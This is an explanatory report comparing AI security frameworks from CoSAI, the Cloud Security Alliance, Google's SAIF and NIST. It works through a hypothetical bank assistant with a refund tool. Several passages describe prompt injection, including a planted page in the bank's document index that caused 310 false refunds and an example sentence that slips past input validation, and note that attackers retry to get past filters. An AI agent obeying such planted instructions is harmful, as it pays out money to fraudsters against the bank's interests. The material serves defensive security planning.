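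The Cloud Security Alliance also publishes guidelines for each role, which show what "shared" can mean in practice. For example, control A&A-02 requires an independent assessment at least once a year. Model and application providers must hire qualified assessors independent of the teams that build and run the system. Under the *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)*, the customer is responsible for obtaining the provider's audit report or certificate, looking for gaps that matter to its own use, and raising concerns.

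The guidelines do not always separate the roles so well. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) and *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) contain identical advice for the same control, and this advice also appears in the section for all providers. A company that fine-tunes a model and one that builds a chat window would have to work out for themselves how their roles differ.

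The schemes may grow closer, because the Coalition for Secure AI (2026) has since welcomed the Alliance to its technical steering committee.

### One control in three arrangements

Model file integrity is a good test of these schemes because the company responsible for it depends on the arrangement.

When the bank uses a model through an interface, the provider has the model file. The provider should sign the file after training and check the signature before loading it. CoSAI assigns signing to the model provider and checking to whoever serves the model. These may be different companies if the bank reaches the model through a cloud platform. Google gives the bank no part in this control. The bank can still ask for a fixed model version and advance notice of changes, and it can send the same test questions every day. A sudden change in the answers might reveal that someone had replaced the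 model, but probably not that someone had added a backdoor.

Suppose the bank instead downloads an open-weight model and runs it on rented cloud machines. The developer's responsibility may end when it publishes the weights and, ideally, a signature. The bank has to check that signature and restrict who can replace the stored file. The cloud company protects the hardware and separates the bank's machines from other customers' machines, but it has no reason to know which model the bank meant to load. For this arrangement, CoSAI makes the customer responsible for procuring, deploying and ensuring the safety of the model. If the developer didn't sign the file, the bank can at least record the file's hash when it approves the model, to detect later changes.

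If the bank trains a model in-house, it becomes a creator and has to protect the data, training code and checkpoints as well as the finished file. The same team might then train, sign and approve the model, with no customer outside the bank asking for evidence, so a second team should check its work. Many in-house models start from someone else's open weights, and the bank has to verify that original download too.

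| Arrangement | Who acts | Who supplies evidence | Who bears the remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model used through an interface | The provider signs, stores and checks the file; the bank tests the answers | The provider, through audit reports and notices of changes | The bank, except for losses the provider must cover by contract or law |
| Open-weight model in a rented cloud | The developer signs; the bank verifies and stores; the cloud company protects the machines | The developer, through a signature and build records; the cloud company, through audits and attestation | Mostly the bank, because open-weight licences commonly disclaim liability |
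| Model trained in-house | The bank does all of it, apart from securing any rented machines | The bank's build records and an independent assessor | The bank |

The bank appears in every row of the last column because its customers deal with the bank, not its suppliers. CoSAI cites a case in which a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a customer $812.02 after the airline's chatbot contradicted its policy on bereavement fares. A bank may recover some of its loss from a supplier under their contract, but often not all. Suppose a tampered model costs the bank £400,000 in compensation, and the contract caps the provider's liability at one year's fees of £60,000. The bank would bear the other £340,000, even if the provider was entirely at fault.

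### What a customer can check

The bank itself can check the signature on a file it downloads, check an attestation report from a machine that supports confidential computing, and test its own assistant by attacking it. It needs evidence from suppliers to verify the other controls.

CoSAI recommends asking a model provider for at least documentation of its training data, the results of bias tests and red teaming, a software bill of materials, and a model card, which describes the model's origins, test results and intended use. It recommends asking a cloud or platform company for at least a summary of its penetration tests, its commitments on incident response, and a SOC 2 Type II report. For this report, an independent auditor examines whether the company's controls worked over a period of months, instead of only checking their design on one day.

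The bank should read the scope of such a report before its conclusion. An audit of the provider's web service may not cover the training cluster, where an insider could have altered the weights. The dates also matter, because a report on last year's controls is weak evidence about a serving system the provider introduced this spring. The same checks apply to ISO certificates, which also have a scope and a date.

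The Alliance offers a more specific check, a 320-question assessment called the AI-CAIQ. A supplier can reach Level 1 of the Alliance's STAR for AI programme by submitting its answers to a registry. These answers are only the supplier's own account, but having them on record makes them easier to compare with a competitor's and harder to deny after an incident. Level 2 requires certification by an outside auditor.

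A bank can learn more about particular attacks from the reports model providers publish about their own tests than from a general audit. Anthropic's figures for prompt injection, for instance, show how much the results depend on the number of attempts. But the provider chooses which tests to publish, and it tests its model without the bank's system prompt, documents and refund tool. The bank therefore still needs its own red team, even if the provider's results are good.

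This evidence doesn't determine who pays for a failure. CoSAI leaves penalties, liability and remedies to law, contracts and governance policy, and advises organisations to cover them in their contracts with suppliers. The bank's contract should require the model provider to give notice before changing the model, report incidents by a set deadline, and give investigators access to the records of the bank's own conversations. A large bank may be able to negotiate these terms, but a small firm on standard terms probably can't, so it has to decide whether the service is safe enough for its purpose without them.

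### When each party assumes another has acted

Critics of shared responsibility object that it can leave a control with no owner, because each party assumes that another has done the work. Suppose the bank keeps its document index on a rented AI platform. The platform company expects the bank to review the documents, while the bank thinks the platform scans them for planted instructions. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Who's Responsible When AI Goes Wrong?* (2026) describes how, after an attack, the model provider blames the configuration, the cloud company blames its customer, and the application team blames the model's limitations.

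CoSAI's answer is to have one accountable party, but its own framework does not always follow this rule. The table that assigns responsibility for prompts marks retrieved documents on a rented platform as "Shared", which is the same problem the bank has. Two parties also share accountability for the most autonomous agents, where a clear owner would matter most. For rented infrastructure, the summary table marks several layers as both "customer-owned" and "provider-managed". The detailed tables are clearer and make the provider responsible for the hardware and the customer responsible for the model and the software that serves it. CoSAI gives examples of the framework but no data on whether organisations that adopt it have fewer incidents or resolve them faster.

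The rule could also discourage useful overlap between security controls. CoSAI wants a single accountable party "to prevent overlaps", but a provider's filter and a bank's filter may catch different attacks, and neither company should switch its filter off because the other is accountable for filtering. The bank can avoid this by listing the two filters as separate activities, each with its own owner.

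The same method works for anything marked "shared". For the document index, the bank could record that the platform company encrypts the index and logs every change, the bank's documents team approves each page, and its security team compares the index with the approved pages every hour. Each owner then has to show evidence that it does its task. In the attack that led to 310 false payments, the intruder added the page at 01:52, so an hourly comparison could have found it before 03:00. If nobody will accept one of the tasks, the bank learns before release that the control is missing, and can lower the refund limit or leave out the refund tool.

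## Finding gaps by mapping controls to risks

A risk map can show the bank which risks a missing control leaves open. CoSAI draws the links between controls and risks as a diagram, partly so that users can see which risks have several layers of defence. The bank can also record the links as ones and zeros in a table, with a column for each risk, and add up each column to count the controls that address that risk.

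### Coverage

Let *M*(*c*, *r*) be 1 if control *c* addresses risk *r* according to the map, and 0 if it doesn't. Let *x*(*c*) be 1 if the organisation has control *c* in place, and 0 if it hasn't. The coverage of risk *r* is the sum over all controls

coverage(*r*) = Σ *M*(*c*, *r*) · *x*(*c*),

which is the number of controls in place against that risk. It is also worth counting how many layers these controls come from, since four controls on the same servers may protect less than two in different parts of the system.

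In December 2026, Google's list had 24 controls: four for data, four for infrastructure, three for the model, five for the application, four for assurance and four for governance. Seven of the eight assurance and governance controls apply to every risk, so including them would add seven to every count without distinguishing between risks. Without those two groups, 16 controls remain, with 40 links to the 15 risks. An organisation with all 16 in place would have the following coverage.

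| Risk | Controls | Layers they come from |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive data disclosure | 8 | Data, model, application |
| Data poisoning | 5 | Data, infrastructure |
| Rogue actions | 4 | Model, application |
| Model source tampering | 4 | Infrastructure |
| Inferred sensitive data | 3 | Data, model |
| Prompt injection | 3 | Model |
| Model exfiltration | 3 | Infrastructure |
| Excessive data handling | 2 | Data, application |
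| Unauthorised training data | 2 | Data |
| Model deployment tampering | 1 | Infrastructure |
| Denial of ML service | 1 | Application |
| Model reverse engineering | 1 | Application |
| Insecure integrated component | 1 | Application |
| Model evasion | 1 | Model |
| Insecure model output | 1 | Model |

Ten of the 15 risks have controls in only one layer, and six have only one control. Data poisoning has five controls, but four of them are in infrastructure. All three controls against prompt injection are in the model layer. Limiting an agent's permissions, an application control, can also do a lot to contain a successful injection, but Google maps that control to rogue actions instead.

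Some of the low counts come from how the list was written. Google describes output filtering as a way to block "insecure output" but doesn't link it to the risk called insecure model output. The list also names one risk "Insecure Integrated System", where the risk map has "Insecure Integrated Component", so a program that matched the names exactly would find no controls for that risk. Google's *Risk Self Assessment*, a short questionnaire on the same website, lists four controls for data poisoning instead of five, because it leaves out inventory, and four for model exfiltration instead of three. An organisation should check the links between controls and risks before relying on the totals.

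### The bank's assistant

The bank can use only nine of the 16 controls because it rents its model. Suppose it has six of them in place when it reviews the assistant before release. It masks and deletes customer data in its logs, filters what customers type, and requires a login and limits the number of questions. It also tells customers how it uses their data, has employees approve refunds over £50, and logs what the assistant does. It has no output filter, nobody has tested the assistant by attacking it, and the refund tool accepts any account and any amount.

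| Risk | In place | Missing | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive data disclosure | User data management, disclosures, approval, observability | Output filter, adversarial testing, agent permissions | 4 of 7 |
| Excessive data handling | User data management, disclosures | None | 2 of 2 |
| Rogue actions | Approval, observability | Output filter, agent permissions | 2 of 4 |
| Prompt injection | Input filter | Output filter, adversarial testing | 1 of 3 |
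| Denial of ML service | Access management | None | 1 of 1 |
| Model reverse engineering | Access management | None | 1 of 1 |
| Inferred sensitive data | None | Output filter, adversarial testing | 0 of 2 |
| Insecure integrated component | None | Agent permissions | 0 of 1 |
| Model evasion | None | Adversarial testing | 0 of 1 |
| Insecure model output | None | Adversarial testing | 0 of 1 |

Four risks have no coverage. Adversarial testing would give three of them a control, and agent permissions would do the same for the fourth. The bank should start with permissions and limit what the refund tool can do, because that gap could cost it the most. A single planted instruction could make the tool send money to a stranger. Testing would fill more empty rows, but testing a rented model only reveals weaknesses that someone then has to fix in another way.

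The coverage of 1 for prompt injection is also misleading, because the filter checks only what customers type. If the bank lists each route into the model in its own row, coverage is 1 for the chat window and 0 for the document index.

The other five risks on the map are data poisoning, unauthorised training data, model theft, tampering with the model's source, and tampering with its deployment. The bank can't apply any of the listed controls against these risks, so it depends on the provider. It should enter a 1 only where it has evidence from the provider, such as an audit report that covers the relevant systems, and a 0 where it doesn't yet know.

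A map also can't show missing controls for a risk it doesn't list, such as the false page in the document index that led to 310 payments. The bank needs to add a row for false pages with these controls: signed approvals, a restricted key for the indexing software, and the hourly comparison with the approved pages.

### Why a count is not strength

Suppose the bank has two filters, each of which stops 90% of attacks. If they fail independently, 1% of attacks (0.1 × 0.1) get past both. If the same attacks get past both filters, the second adds nothing and 10% get through. Coverage is 2 in both cases. A single control that stopped 99% of attacks would work as well as the independent pair, but coverage would be only 1.

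Most real pairs fall somewhere in between. Let *q*₁ and *q*₂ be the shares of attacks that the two filters miss, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if two equally good filters miss exactly the same attacks. Then the share that gets past both is

*q*₁*q*₂ + ρ √(*q*₁(1 − *q*₁) *q*₂(1 − *q*₂)).

When *q*₁ and *q*₂ are both 0.1, this is 0.01 + 0.09ρ. If the correlation is 0.5, then 5.5% of attacks get through, compared with 1% in the independent case.

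The bank can estimate the overlap by running the same 500 attacks through both filters. If each filter misses 50 and the misses are independent, about five attacks will get past both. If 30 get past both instead, adding the second filter has raised the number stopped from 450 to 470, rather than the 495 the bank might have expected. The filters may stop a smaller share of real attacks, because an attacker who can retry will look for wording that gets past both, and adaptive attacks have succeeded against combined filters before.

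Controls in different layers are more likely to fail for different reasons. A cleverly worded letter might get past a filter, but it can't create a matching charge in the payment records. Counting layers is therefore useful, but only as a rough guide, since the refund logs and the rule that checks those records may be on servers that one stolen administrator password opens. For its most serious risks, the bank should ask what single event could disable every control in the row.

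A more refined calculation would replace each 1 with the share of attacks that the control stops. The bank could measure this share for a filter, at least against known attacks. Nobody has a meaningful figure for staff training or an inventory, and multiplying guesses would produce a result that looks more precise than it is.

### Do organisations that follow frameworks suffer less harm?

Nobody appears to have published a study comparing incidents at organisations that adopted SAIF, or another layered AI framework, with incidents at similar organisations that didn't. The nearest evidence comes from ordinary cybersecurity, and there is little of it. *Applying a Practical, Evidence-Based Approach to Cybersecurity Controls*, from Indiana University's cybersecurity centre (CACR), describes "clawing together" whatever systematic studies the centre can find.

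Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme covering five areas of basic technical control, has the most striking figures. Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024) cites 2022 insurance data in which certified organisations made 80% fewer claims than uncertified ones with the same policy. The government's overview page, *Cyber Essentials scheme*, now puts the reduction at 92%.

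However, organisations choose whether to seek certification, and few do. Ten years after the launch, just over 31,000 of more than 5 million eligible organisations held a certificate, according to The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics*. Certified organisations may be more careful in other ways. If they would have made half as many claims as others even without the scheme, then the scheme reduced their claims by 60%, not 80%. Carefulness alone would have to cut claims by 80% to explain the whole difference, so the scheme probably helps, but the data can't show how much.

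Pye Tait Consulting also surveyed 606 current and former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never been certified. Of the holders, 82% were confident that the controls protect against common threats. This figure measures belief, and the evaluators note that holders may have been more inclined towards security from the start and may be overconfident.

Another figure used to support Cyber Essentials was calculated in much the same way as coverage. Researchers invented four companies, drew 200 known vulnerabilities at random and found that 137 could affect the companies. The scheme's controls fully or partly dealt with 98.5% of these. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024), a review of research on security controls, predicts that the real benefit will be well below that. The researchers assumed that companies install updates promptly, which many don't, and real attackers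 don't choose vulnerabilities at random.

The review covered 18 field studies, 11 from industry and seven from universities, that linked controls at real organisations to incidents, claims or losses. It found that the most effective measure was reducing the number of exposed systems and services, followed by installing security updates quickly. In one study by the insurance broker Marsh, organisations that "hardened" their systems, for instance by switching off features they didn't need, were 5.58 times less likely to make a claim.

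A Microsoft study found that multifactor login cut the risk of an account being compromised by 99%, but of all the controls tested in Marsh's data, it had the weakest link to fewer claims. Companies may have switched it on for only some accounts, or Marsh's clients may face more capable attackers. The review concludes that how an organisation implements a control matters more than whether it has it. This is a serious problem for the coverage formula, because *x*(*c*) records only whether a control is present.

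None of the 18 studies was a randomised trial, and organisations with one good control often have others. For example, organisations with multifactor login were less likely to pay a ransom after an attack (69% compared with 81%). Multifactor login doesn't restore encrypted files, so these organisations were probably better run in general. Researchers have also concentrated on controls they can observe from outside a network, so a lack of evidence for an internal control doesn't mean that it fails.

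The evidence for AI systems comes mainly from surveys. IBM's annual study of data breaches covered 602 organisations in 2026. Joos (2026) reports that 92% of those with an AI-related incident had inadequate access controls on their AI systems. For comparison, ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars* reports that 40% of organisations used access controls on AI models and data. If the two percentages measured the same thing, an organisation without such controls would be nearly eight times as likely to report an AI-related incident as one with them.

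The two figures probably measure different things. An organisation with weak controls might count as "inadequate" in the first figure and as a user of controls in the second. People also tend to judge a control more harshly after it has failed. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) explains that the study looked only at organisations that had suffered a breach. The study therefore can't show how many others avoided one because of their controls.

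Insurance claims could eventually provide better evidence, as they did for Cyber Essentials. But most insurers aren't currently set up to track claims that involve AI, and they record the losses under labels such as cyber or product liability, according to a report by the insurer Allianz described in *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (Hinton, 2026). *RAND Read The Filings* (Hinton, 2026) covers a study in which RAND researchers read insurers' filings and found that many policies don't mention AI at all.

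### Maturity levels and self-assessment

Maturity models try to record how well an organisation does something as well as whether it does it. A typical scale runs from no activity, through informal practice and documented procedures, to a process that the organisation measures and improves. The training company SANS Institute offers a maturity model for AI security in *How mature is your AI security posture?* (2026), with 15 questions and five stages from "Unaware" to "Optimizing". Its instructions cap any answer without documented evidence at stage 2.

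Such a scale would help the bank distinguish a filter that someone installed and forgot from one that a team tests every week. But averaging the stages can hide a serious gap. If the bank were at stage 4 for eight of its nine controls and stage 1 for agent permissions, its average would be 3.7, and the refund tool would still pay anyone. A high stage also shows only that a process is orderly, since the bank could document, measure and review a filter that any determined customer can defeat.

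By contrast, the levels in CMMC, the US Department of Defense's cybersecurity programme for contractors, determine both the requirements and who checks them, according to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026). Contractors at Level 1 assess themselves against 15 requirements. Level 2 has 110 requirements, and an outside assessor has to check them if the contractor handles sensitive defence information. Level 3 adds 24 more and an assessment by the department. The department created the programme after its inspector general found in 2019 that contractors weren't consistently meeting the existing rules.

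In July 2026, it suspended the phase that would have introduced the outside assessments. In a survey of 302 contractors that May, the average self-assessed score had risen in a year from 33 to 51 out of a possible 110, but the share who were very or extremely confident in their score's accuracy had fallen from 89% to 65%, as Infosecurity Magazine's *US Defense Contractors Admit Their Rising CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (2026) reports.

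Until 2023, British government departments rated their own security and nobody checked the answers. The National Audit Office's *Government cyber resilience* (2025) calls the resulting data "limited and subjective". Under a new scheme, 35 organisations assessed 72 of their critical systems, and independent reviewers examined 58 of them. According to the report, departments had largely overestimated their resilience, particularly those with the least mature security. If companies behave the same way, self-assessment is least likely to reveal gaps in the organisations that most need to find them.

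An organisation's confidence is also a poor guide to how well it controls its AI agents. *The Most Confident Firms Reported The Most AI Agent Incidents* (Hinton, 2026) describes a survey of 2,551 security and technology leaders, commissioned by the security company RSA. Of those who were extremely confident that they could find every AI agent in their organisation, 49% reported an incident involving an agent, compared with 17% of the least confident. Some may have become confident because they invested in security after an incident. Organisations that look harder may also notice more incidents, and those with many agents have more that can go wrong. The survey doesn't show that confidence causes incidents, but an insurer or customer shouldn't accept confidence as proof that an organisation has its agents under control.

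A questionnaire can miss important differences in risk even if everyone answers honestly. For rogue actions, Google's self-assessment asks only whether an organisation builds or deploys agents that can act for users. The bank would answer yes whether its refund tool could pay anyone or only reverse an existing charge. Google offers the questionnaire to start conversations. CoSAI has archived its own version in favour of a tool that lists risks and controls for each role without giving scores.

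Another common weakness is an incident response plan that nobody has tested. *Adopted, Not Rehearsed* (Hinton, 2026) reports a survey of more than 1,800 security professionals by the professional association ISACA, in which 64% said their organisation had never rehearsed an AI incident and only 8% said it did so regularly. Many organisations that don't rehearse regularly may still have a written plan, so they could truthfully tick "incident response" on a checklist.

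The bank should therefore attach evidence to every 1 in its table: the test, result, date and tester. Evidence about a filter should expire when the provider changes the model. Evidence for employee approval should include a trial as well as a copy of the policy. A colleague from another team could add 20 false refund requests to a normal week's work and count how many the staff approve. If they approve eight, the bank should redesign the approval screen and repeat the trial before counting approval as a control in place.

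## Comparison with the NIST Cybersecurity Framework and control catalogue

The bank had a security programme long before it built an assistant, and its auditors already ask for evidence in that programme's terms. Many organisations take such terms from two general NIST publications, the Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) and the control catalogue SP 800-53. Keeping separate records based on Google's map would give the same staff extra work, so it matters how much of the assistant's security the existing records can cover.

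### Outcomes and controls

CSF 2.0 describes the results an organisation should achieve but does not prescribe how to achieve them. Its six functions are Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. Govern covers strategy, responsibilities and policy, and Witte wants it to be central to all the others. The functions are divided into categories, and the categories into 106 subcategories. For example, subcategory PR.DS-01 belongs to the Data Security (DS) category of the Protect (PR) function. Under it, an organisation should protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of stored data.

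A profile applies the framework to a particular case. The bank could write one profile of the outcomes it achieves now and another of those it wants, and the differences would be its gaps. A community profile sets out priorities for organisations with shared interests. NIST has written them for sectors including manufacturing, finance and telecommunications.

SP 800-53 lists safeguards instead of outcomes. It has 20 families of controls, such as access control (AC), system and communications protection (SC), and system and information integrity (SI). A number in brackets marks an enhancement, which strengthens a basic control. SC-07 protects the boundary of a system, and SC-07(10) adds measures to stop data leaving it. Many controls contain blanks for the organisation to fill in, such as how often to scan for vulnerabilities. To choose its controls, an organisation rates the potential harm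 from a security failure as low, moderate or high, and starts from the baseline, a ready-made selection of controls, for that rating.

Neither the NIST Cybersecurity Framework nor the control catalogue divides a system into data, model, application and infrastructure. The framework's outcome PR.DS-01 applies to the bank's payroll data as well as to its training data, model weights and document index. The engineer who maintains the index must therefore work out which of the framework's 106 outcomes apply to it.

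### The Cyber AI Profile

NIST has begun to adapt the CSF to AI in a community profile numbered IR 8596, of which it published a preliminary draft on 16 December 2025. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, divide the subject into three focus areas:

- Secure: protecting an organisation's own AI systems, with their data, supply chains and infrastructure.
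- Defend: using AI for cybersecurity, for example to sort through alerts.
- Thwart: resisting attackers who use AI, for example to write convincing phishing emails.

Only Secure has roughly the same scope as Google's map. Thwart, for example, includes attacks in which someone uses a faked voice to ask a bank clerk to transfer money, which the bank would have to deal with even if it used no AI.

The profile's tables rate every subcategory for each focus area, with 1 for high priority, 2 for moderate and 3 for "foundational". Megas and colleagues call the ratings subjective. The ratings don't measure how hard an outcome is to achieve, and a 3 doesn't mean an organisation can skip the outcome. Under the Secure focus area, 12 of the 21 Govern subcategories outside supply chain management have a 3 and only four have a 1. Two of those four concern telling people what an AI system can and can't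 do.

Megas and colleagues assume that the reader already has a cybersecurity programme, and they describe only what AI adds to it. Where they found nothing to add, they wrote "standard cybersecurity practices apply" in the table. A bank with such a programme can take this to mean that it may continue as before, but a new company with ten employees and a rented model may not have those practices.

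### Stored data and data in use

AI changes some outcomes much more than others, even within the same category. For example, the entries for stored data (PR.DS-01) and data in use (PR.DS-10) differ a great deal.

| Part of the entry | PR.DS-01, stored data | PR.DS-10, data in use |
|---|---|---|
| General considerations | Poisoning and leaks matter greatly for AI, but the remedies are the same as for other software | AI may leak any sensitive data it has access to |
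| Secure | Priority 1; standard practices apply | Priority 1; a search by meaning is harder to control than a database query |
| Defend | Priority 1; fast automated defence needs data it can trust | Priority 1; keep sensitive data out of prompts, redact it at runtime, filter outputs and restrict access |
| Thwart | Priority 2; standard practices apply | Priority 3; standard practices apply |
| SP 800-53 controls listed | 14 | 22 |

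Stored data has the highest priority under Secure, although the bank has nothing new to do. The usual remedies, according to Megas and colleagues, are encryption and backups. These suit theft and accidental loss but are less convincing for poisoning, because a backup of a poisoned dataset is poisoned too. Encryption also wouldn't have stopped the intruder who added the false refund rule to the bank's index, because the intruder had the indexing software's key. SI-07, the integrity control on the same list, is more useful here. The hourly comparison of the index with the approved documents would be one way to implement it.

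For data in use, Megas and colleagues compare two retrieval services. One queries an SQL database, as the bank's website does when it fetches a customer's balance, and programmers can control exactly what it returns. The other uses AI to search by meaning, as the assistant does when it looks for passages that resemble a question. Programmers can't list in advance what it will find, and the model then rewords the result. Megas and colleagues conclude that a model is generally as sensitive as its training data and whatever it can access in use.

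The entry for data in use also has two weaknesses. The practical advice, such as redaction and output filtering, is in the Defend column, which is about AI that protects networks. A team that read only the Secure column for its customer-service assistant would find a good description of the problem but no remedy. The list of 22 controls also omits SI-15, the catalogue's control for output filtering, because NIST copied the lists from its cross-reference between the CSF and SP 800-53, which was not specific to AI.

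A later draft may correct these problems. Megas and colleagues took comments until 30 January 2026. NIST planned to release a fuller draft during the year, but it doesn't appear to have done so by early December.

### Overlays for SP 800-53

Even with a better profile, an engineer would still have to choose the safeguards. NIST is writing control overlays to help with that choice. An overlay adapts SP 800-53 to one kind of system. As NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* explains, its writers can select controls from the catalogue, modify them, add guidance and fill in the blanks. The project covers five uses:

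- generative AI, such as an assistant built on a language model
- predictive AI, which includes systems that classify or forecast
- a single agent
- several agents working together
- the development of AI models.

The project was first called COSAiS, short for "Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems". According to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, the project became COSIS on 20 October 2026 to comply with the executive order on "super intelligence". Documents from before that date keep the old name.

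The most detailed text so far is an outline of the overlay for predictive AI. NIST (2026) assumes that the organisation has a security programme and has already implemented the moderate baseline. NIST matches the attacks in its 2025 taxonomy to controls, identifies the controls that the baseline already includes, and adapts the selection to two examples, a model that predicts equipment failures from sensor data and one that screens job applicants' CVs. The bank's model for sorting complaint letters is closer to the CV screener, because strangers write the text that both models process.

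The outline details 11 controls. Five are in the moderate baseline, so an organisation that already meets that baseline, as the outline assumes, would have to add the other six. NIST keeps the wording of every requirement and adds an explanation to each control. RA-05, on vulnerability scanning, leaves the scanning schedule blank, and NIST fills it in with scans at deployment, after significant changes to the model or its pipeline, and at intervals that depend on the risk.

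The explanations can still change what a control means in practice. AC-06 requires least privilege, which administrators have long applied to staff accounts. NIST extends it to training pipelines, the services that run models, and agents, and suggests that each should have its own identity and that service accounts should reach only specific datasets, model files and computing resources. The change is larger for SC-07(10), "prevent exfiltration", which a security team would normally read as a rule about files leaving the network. In the outline it also covers attackers who extract training data or details of the model through ordinary use, and NIST proposes tests for this.

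NIST lists another 48 controls and enhancements it might include. Input validation, output filtering, provenance and differential privacy are among them, and all four were already in the general catalogue. AI security may therefore need new explanations of existing controls more often than it needs new controls, although NIST asked reviewers to suggest any controls the catalogue lacks.

The overlays are late. NIST planned to publish drafts of an introduction (IR 8605) and the predictive overlay (IR 8605A) by the end of June 2026, but in October the project page still had only the January outline. Separate volumes on generative AI, developers and agents should follow, and NIST hopes to finish the series in 2027. The bank's refund-issuing assistant needs the generative and agent volumes, and the agent volume is planned last. NIST will probably also need to match controls to the attacks on agents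 in the draft taxonomy it released in November 2026.

### Infrastructure and model in the Defense Department's guide

The US Department of Defense's *AI Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (DoD, 2025) lists controls from the same catalogue in two columns, one for the infrastructure layer and one for AI models. The infrastructure layer, which DoD compares to a wrapper around the model, hosts the model, supplies computing power and monitors security. A model can inherit protection from this layer, so a team doesn't have to secure the server room again for each new model.

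DoD lists 15 controls for the design stage, including purchases. Six apply to both infrastructure and models, three only to infrastructure, and six only to models, including provenance and tamper detection. In the table for the development stage, physical access and cryptographic key management apply only to infrastructure. The model column includes all 33 of the catalogue's enhancements on secure design.

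The division affects who has to approve what. The infrastructure layer needs an authorisation to operate, which is a senior official's formal decision to accept the remaining risk. A model needs only a cybersecurity assessment, whose results go into the infrastructure's file along with evidence such as a software bill of materials and test results. Adding a model to an approved system typically doesn't require a new authorisation unless the official decides that the risk has changed.

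This saves time, because a team can replace a model without getting its servers reapproved. But the official shouldn't treat a replacement as routine, because NIST warns in its outline that even minor configuration changes could significantly alter a predictive model's behaviour, and a new model is a much larger change.

DoD's two columns are also coarser than Google's four groups. Data has no column of its own because DoD defines a model as an algorithm and a dataset. The application has no column either, although DoD asks teams to scan any application that supports the model. If the bank used these tables, it would have no obvious place to record the limits on its refund tool, which are among its most important safeguards.

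### One control from each layer

The table takes one control from each of Google's groups and gives the closest match in each NIST publication.

| Google's control | CSF 2.0 subcategory | SP 800-53 control | What the translation loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data: sanitisation of training data | ID.AM-08, manage systems and data throughout their life cycles | SR-04, provenance | Most of it: nobody has to look for poisoned examples |
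| Infrastructure: integrity checks on models and data | PR.DS-01, protect stored data | SI-07, software, firmware and information integrity | Little |
| Model: input filtering | PR.DS-10, protect data in use | SI-10, information input validation | Much: valid text can contain a planted instruction |
| Application: limits on an agent's permissions | PR.AA-05, manage access permissions | AC-06, least privilege | Some: a permission doesn't show whose instructions the agent is following |

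NIST's cross-reference links the subcategory to the control in the last three rows, but not in the first, which pairs ID.AM-08 with SR-04. The first row is the weakest match in other ways too. Megas and colleagues mention data quality under ID.AM-08 because bad data can spread from one system to another, but a team could keep perfect provenance records of a poisoned dataset.

Integrity checks work well for model weights because the weights are stored as files. The bank can hash and sign these files and detect later changes with the tools it uses for other software.

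Input filtering is the control most likely to mislead an auditor when it is translated into SI-10, the NIST control for input validation. Programmers normally validate input by checking its form, such as whether an amount is a number, a date exists and a message is short enough. The sentence "The bank owes £400 to anyone who asks about the March outage" passes all these checks. An auditor who saw the chat window reject a message of a million characters might mark SI-10 as complete even though the bank had no defence against prompt injection.

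An overlay could fix this by explaining what SI-10 requires of a language model. NIST's outline for predictive AI gives similar advice under another control, SI-03(08). It recommends checking incoming data for system commands, much as programs check for SQL injection. This suits a model that reads sensor data, because a command to an operating system has a recognisable form. But an instruction to a language model can be any sentence, so the overlay for generative AI will need different advice.

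Least privilege translates better. In the profile, Megas and colleagues usefully add that AI systems should have their own permissions and that agents should have only those their role requires. But AC-06 doesn't distinguish a customer's request from an instruction in a retrieved letter. If the assistant has permission to issue a refund on the fraudster's own account, the control allows it in either case. The bank still needs its check against the payment records, and an auditor might not think to look for that check under access control.

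### Extending a framework or using a map

The main argument for extending existing frameworks is that organisations can build on work they have already done. NIST points out that many organisations use SP 800-53 and have procedures for planning controls and assessing whether they work. The bank's auditors know how to test AC-06 on a payroll system and can apply much of the same method to an agent. If the assistant runs on servers that passed a physical security audit in March, the bank's staff can reuse that evidence instead of repeating the inspection.

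The general publications also cover subjects that Google's 24 controls treat lightly or not at all. CSF 2.0 includes recovery, and SP 800-53 has control families for physical security, staff screening and contingency planning. These subjects matter for AI systems too, because a stolen badge or an untested backup can do as much damage to them as to any other system.

The breadth of the subcategories makes the profile hard to use for a programmer who has to fix a specific problem quickly. The profile has 318 ratings, three for each of 106 subcategories, and a programmer who found the right row would still not know which component to change. Google's map shows that prompt injection concerns the model's inputs and outputs, and CoSAI's version separates the filter on the chat window from the one around retrieved documents. PR.DS-10 covers both filters without distinguishing them.

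The extended frameworks have also been slower to cover agents. CoSAI added agent components to its map in October 2025, while NIST's agent overlay may not be final until 2027. A control list that changes every few months is hard to write into a contract or to audit from one year to the next, but the bank can't wait for NIST's overlay because its assistant is already issuing refunds.

A company without a security programme may find Google's shorter list easier to start with, but it still needs basic security measures such as patches and login controls, which Google assumes are in place. The map can help the company see what is special about its AI system, and the CSF is a better guide to everything else it has to build.

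The bank can keep the SP 800-53 numbers that its auditors expect and also add a column for the component, as DoD did with its two layers but in finer detail. SI-10 would then have separate lines for the chat window and the retrieved documents, like the rows in the bank's risk table, so the programmer can see which input needs a filter.

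## Comparison with asset matrices, zero trust and ISO management standards

Adding a column for the component turns a list of controls into a grid. Sounil Yu, a security specialist, did much the same with the CSF about ten years ago in his Cyber Defense Matrix. Its rows are five asset classes: devices, applications, networks, data and users. Its columns are the CSF's functions, except Govern, which NIST added later. Each of the 25 cells covers one way of defending one class of asset. A bank would put its second login factor under users and Protect, its network alarms under networks and Detect, and its backups under data and Recover.

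In *The Cyber Defense Matrix*, on the Cloud Security Alliance's website, Yu recalls that every security vendor had its own jargon, which made it hard to tell what each product did. He wanted one structure for comparing the products with his organisation's needs. In a comment that NIST (2023) published, he called the CSF one-dimensional and asked the agency to learn from the second dimension of his matrix.

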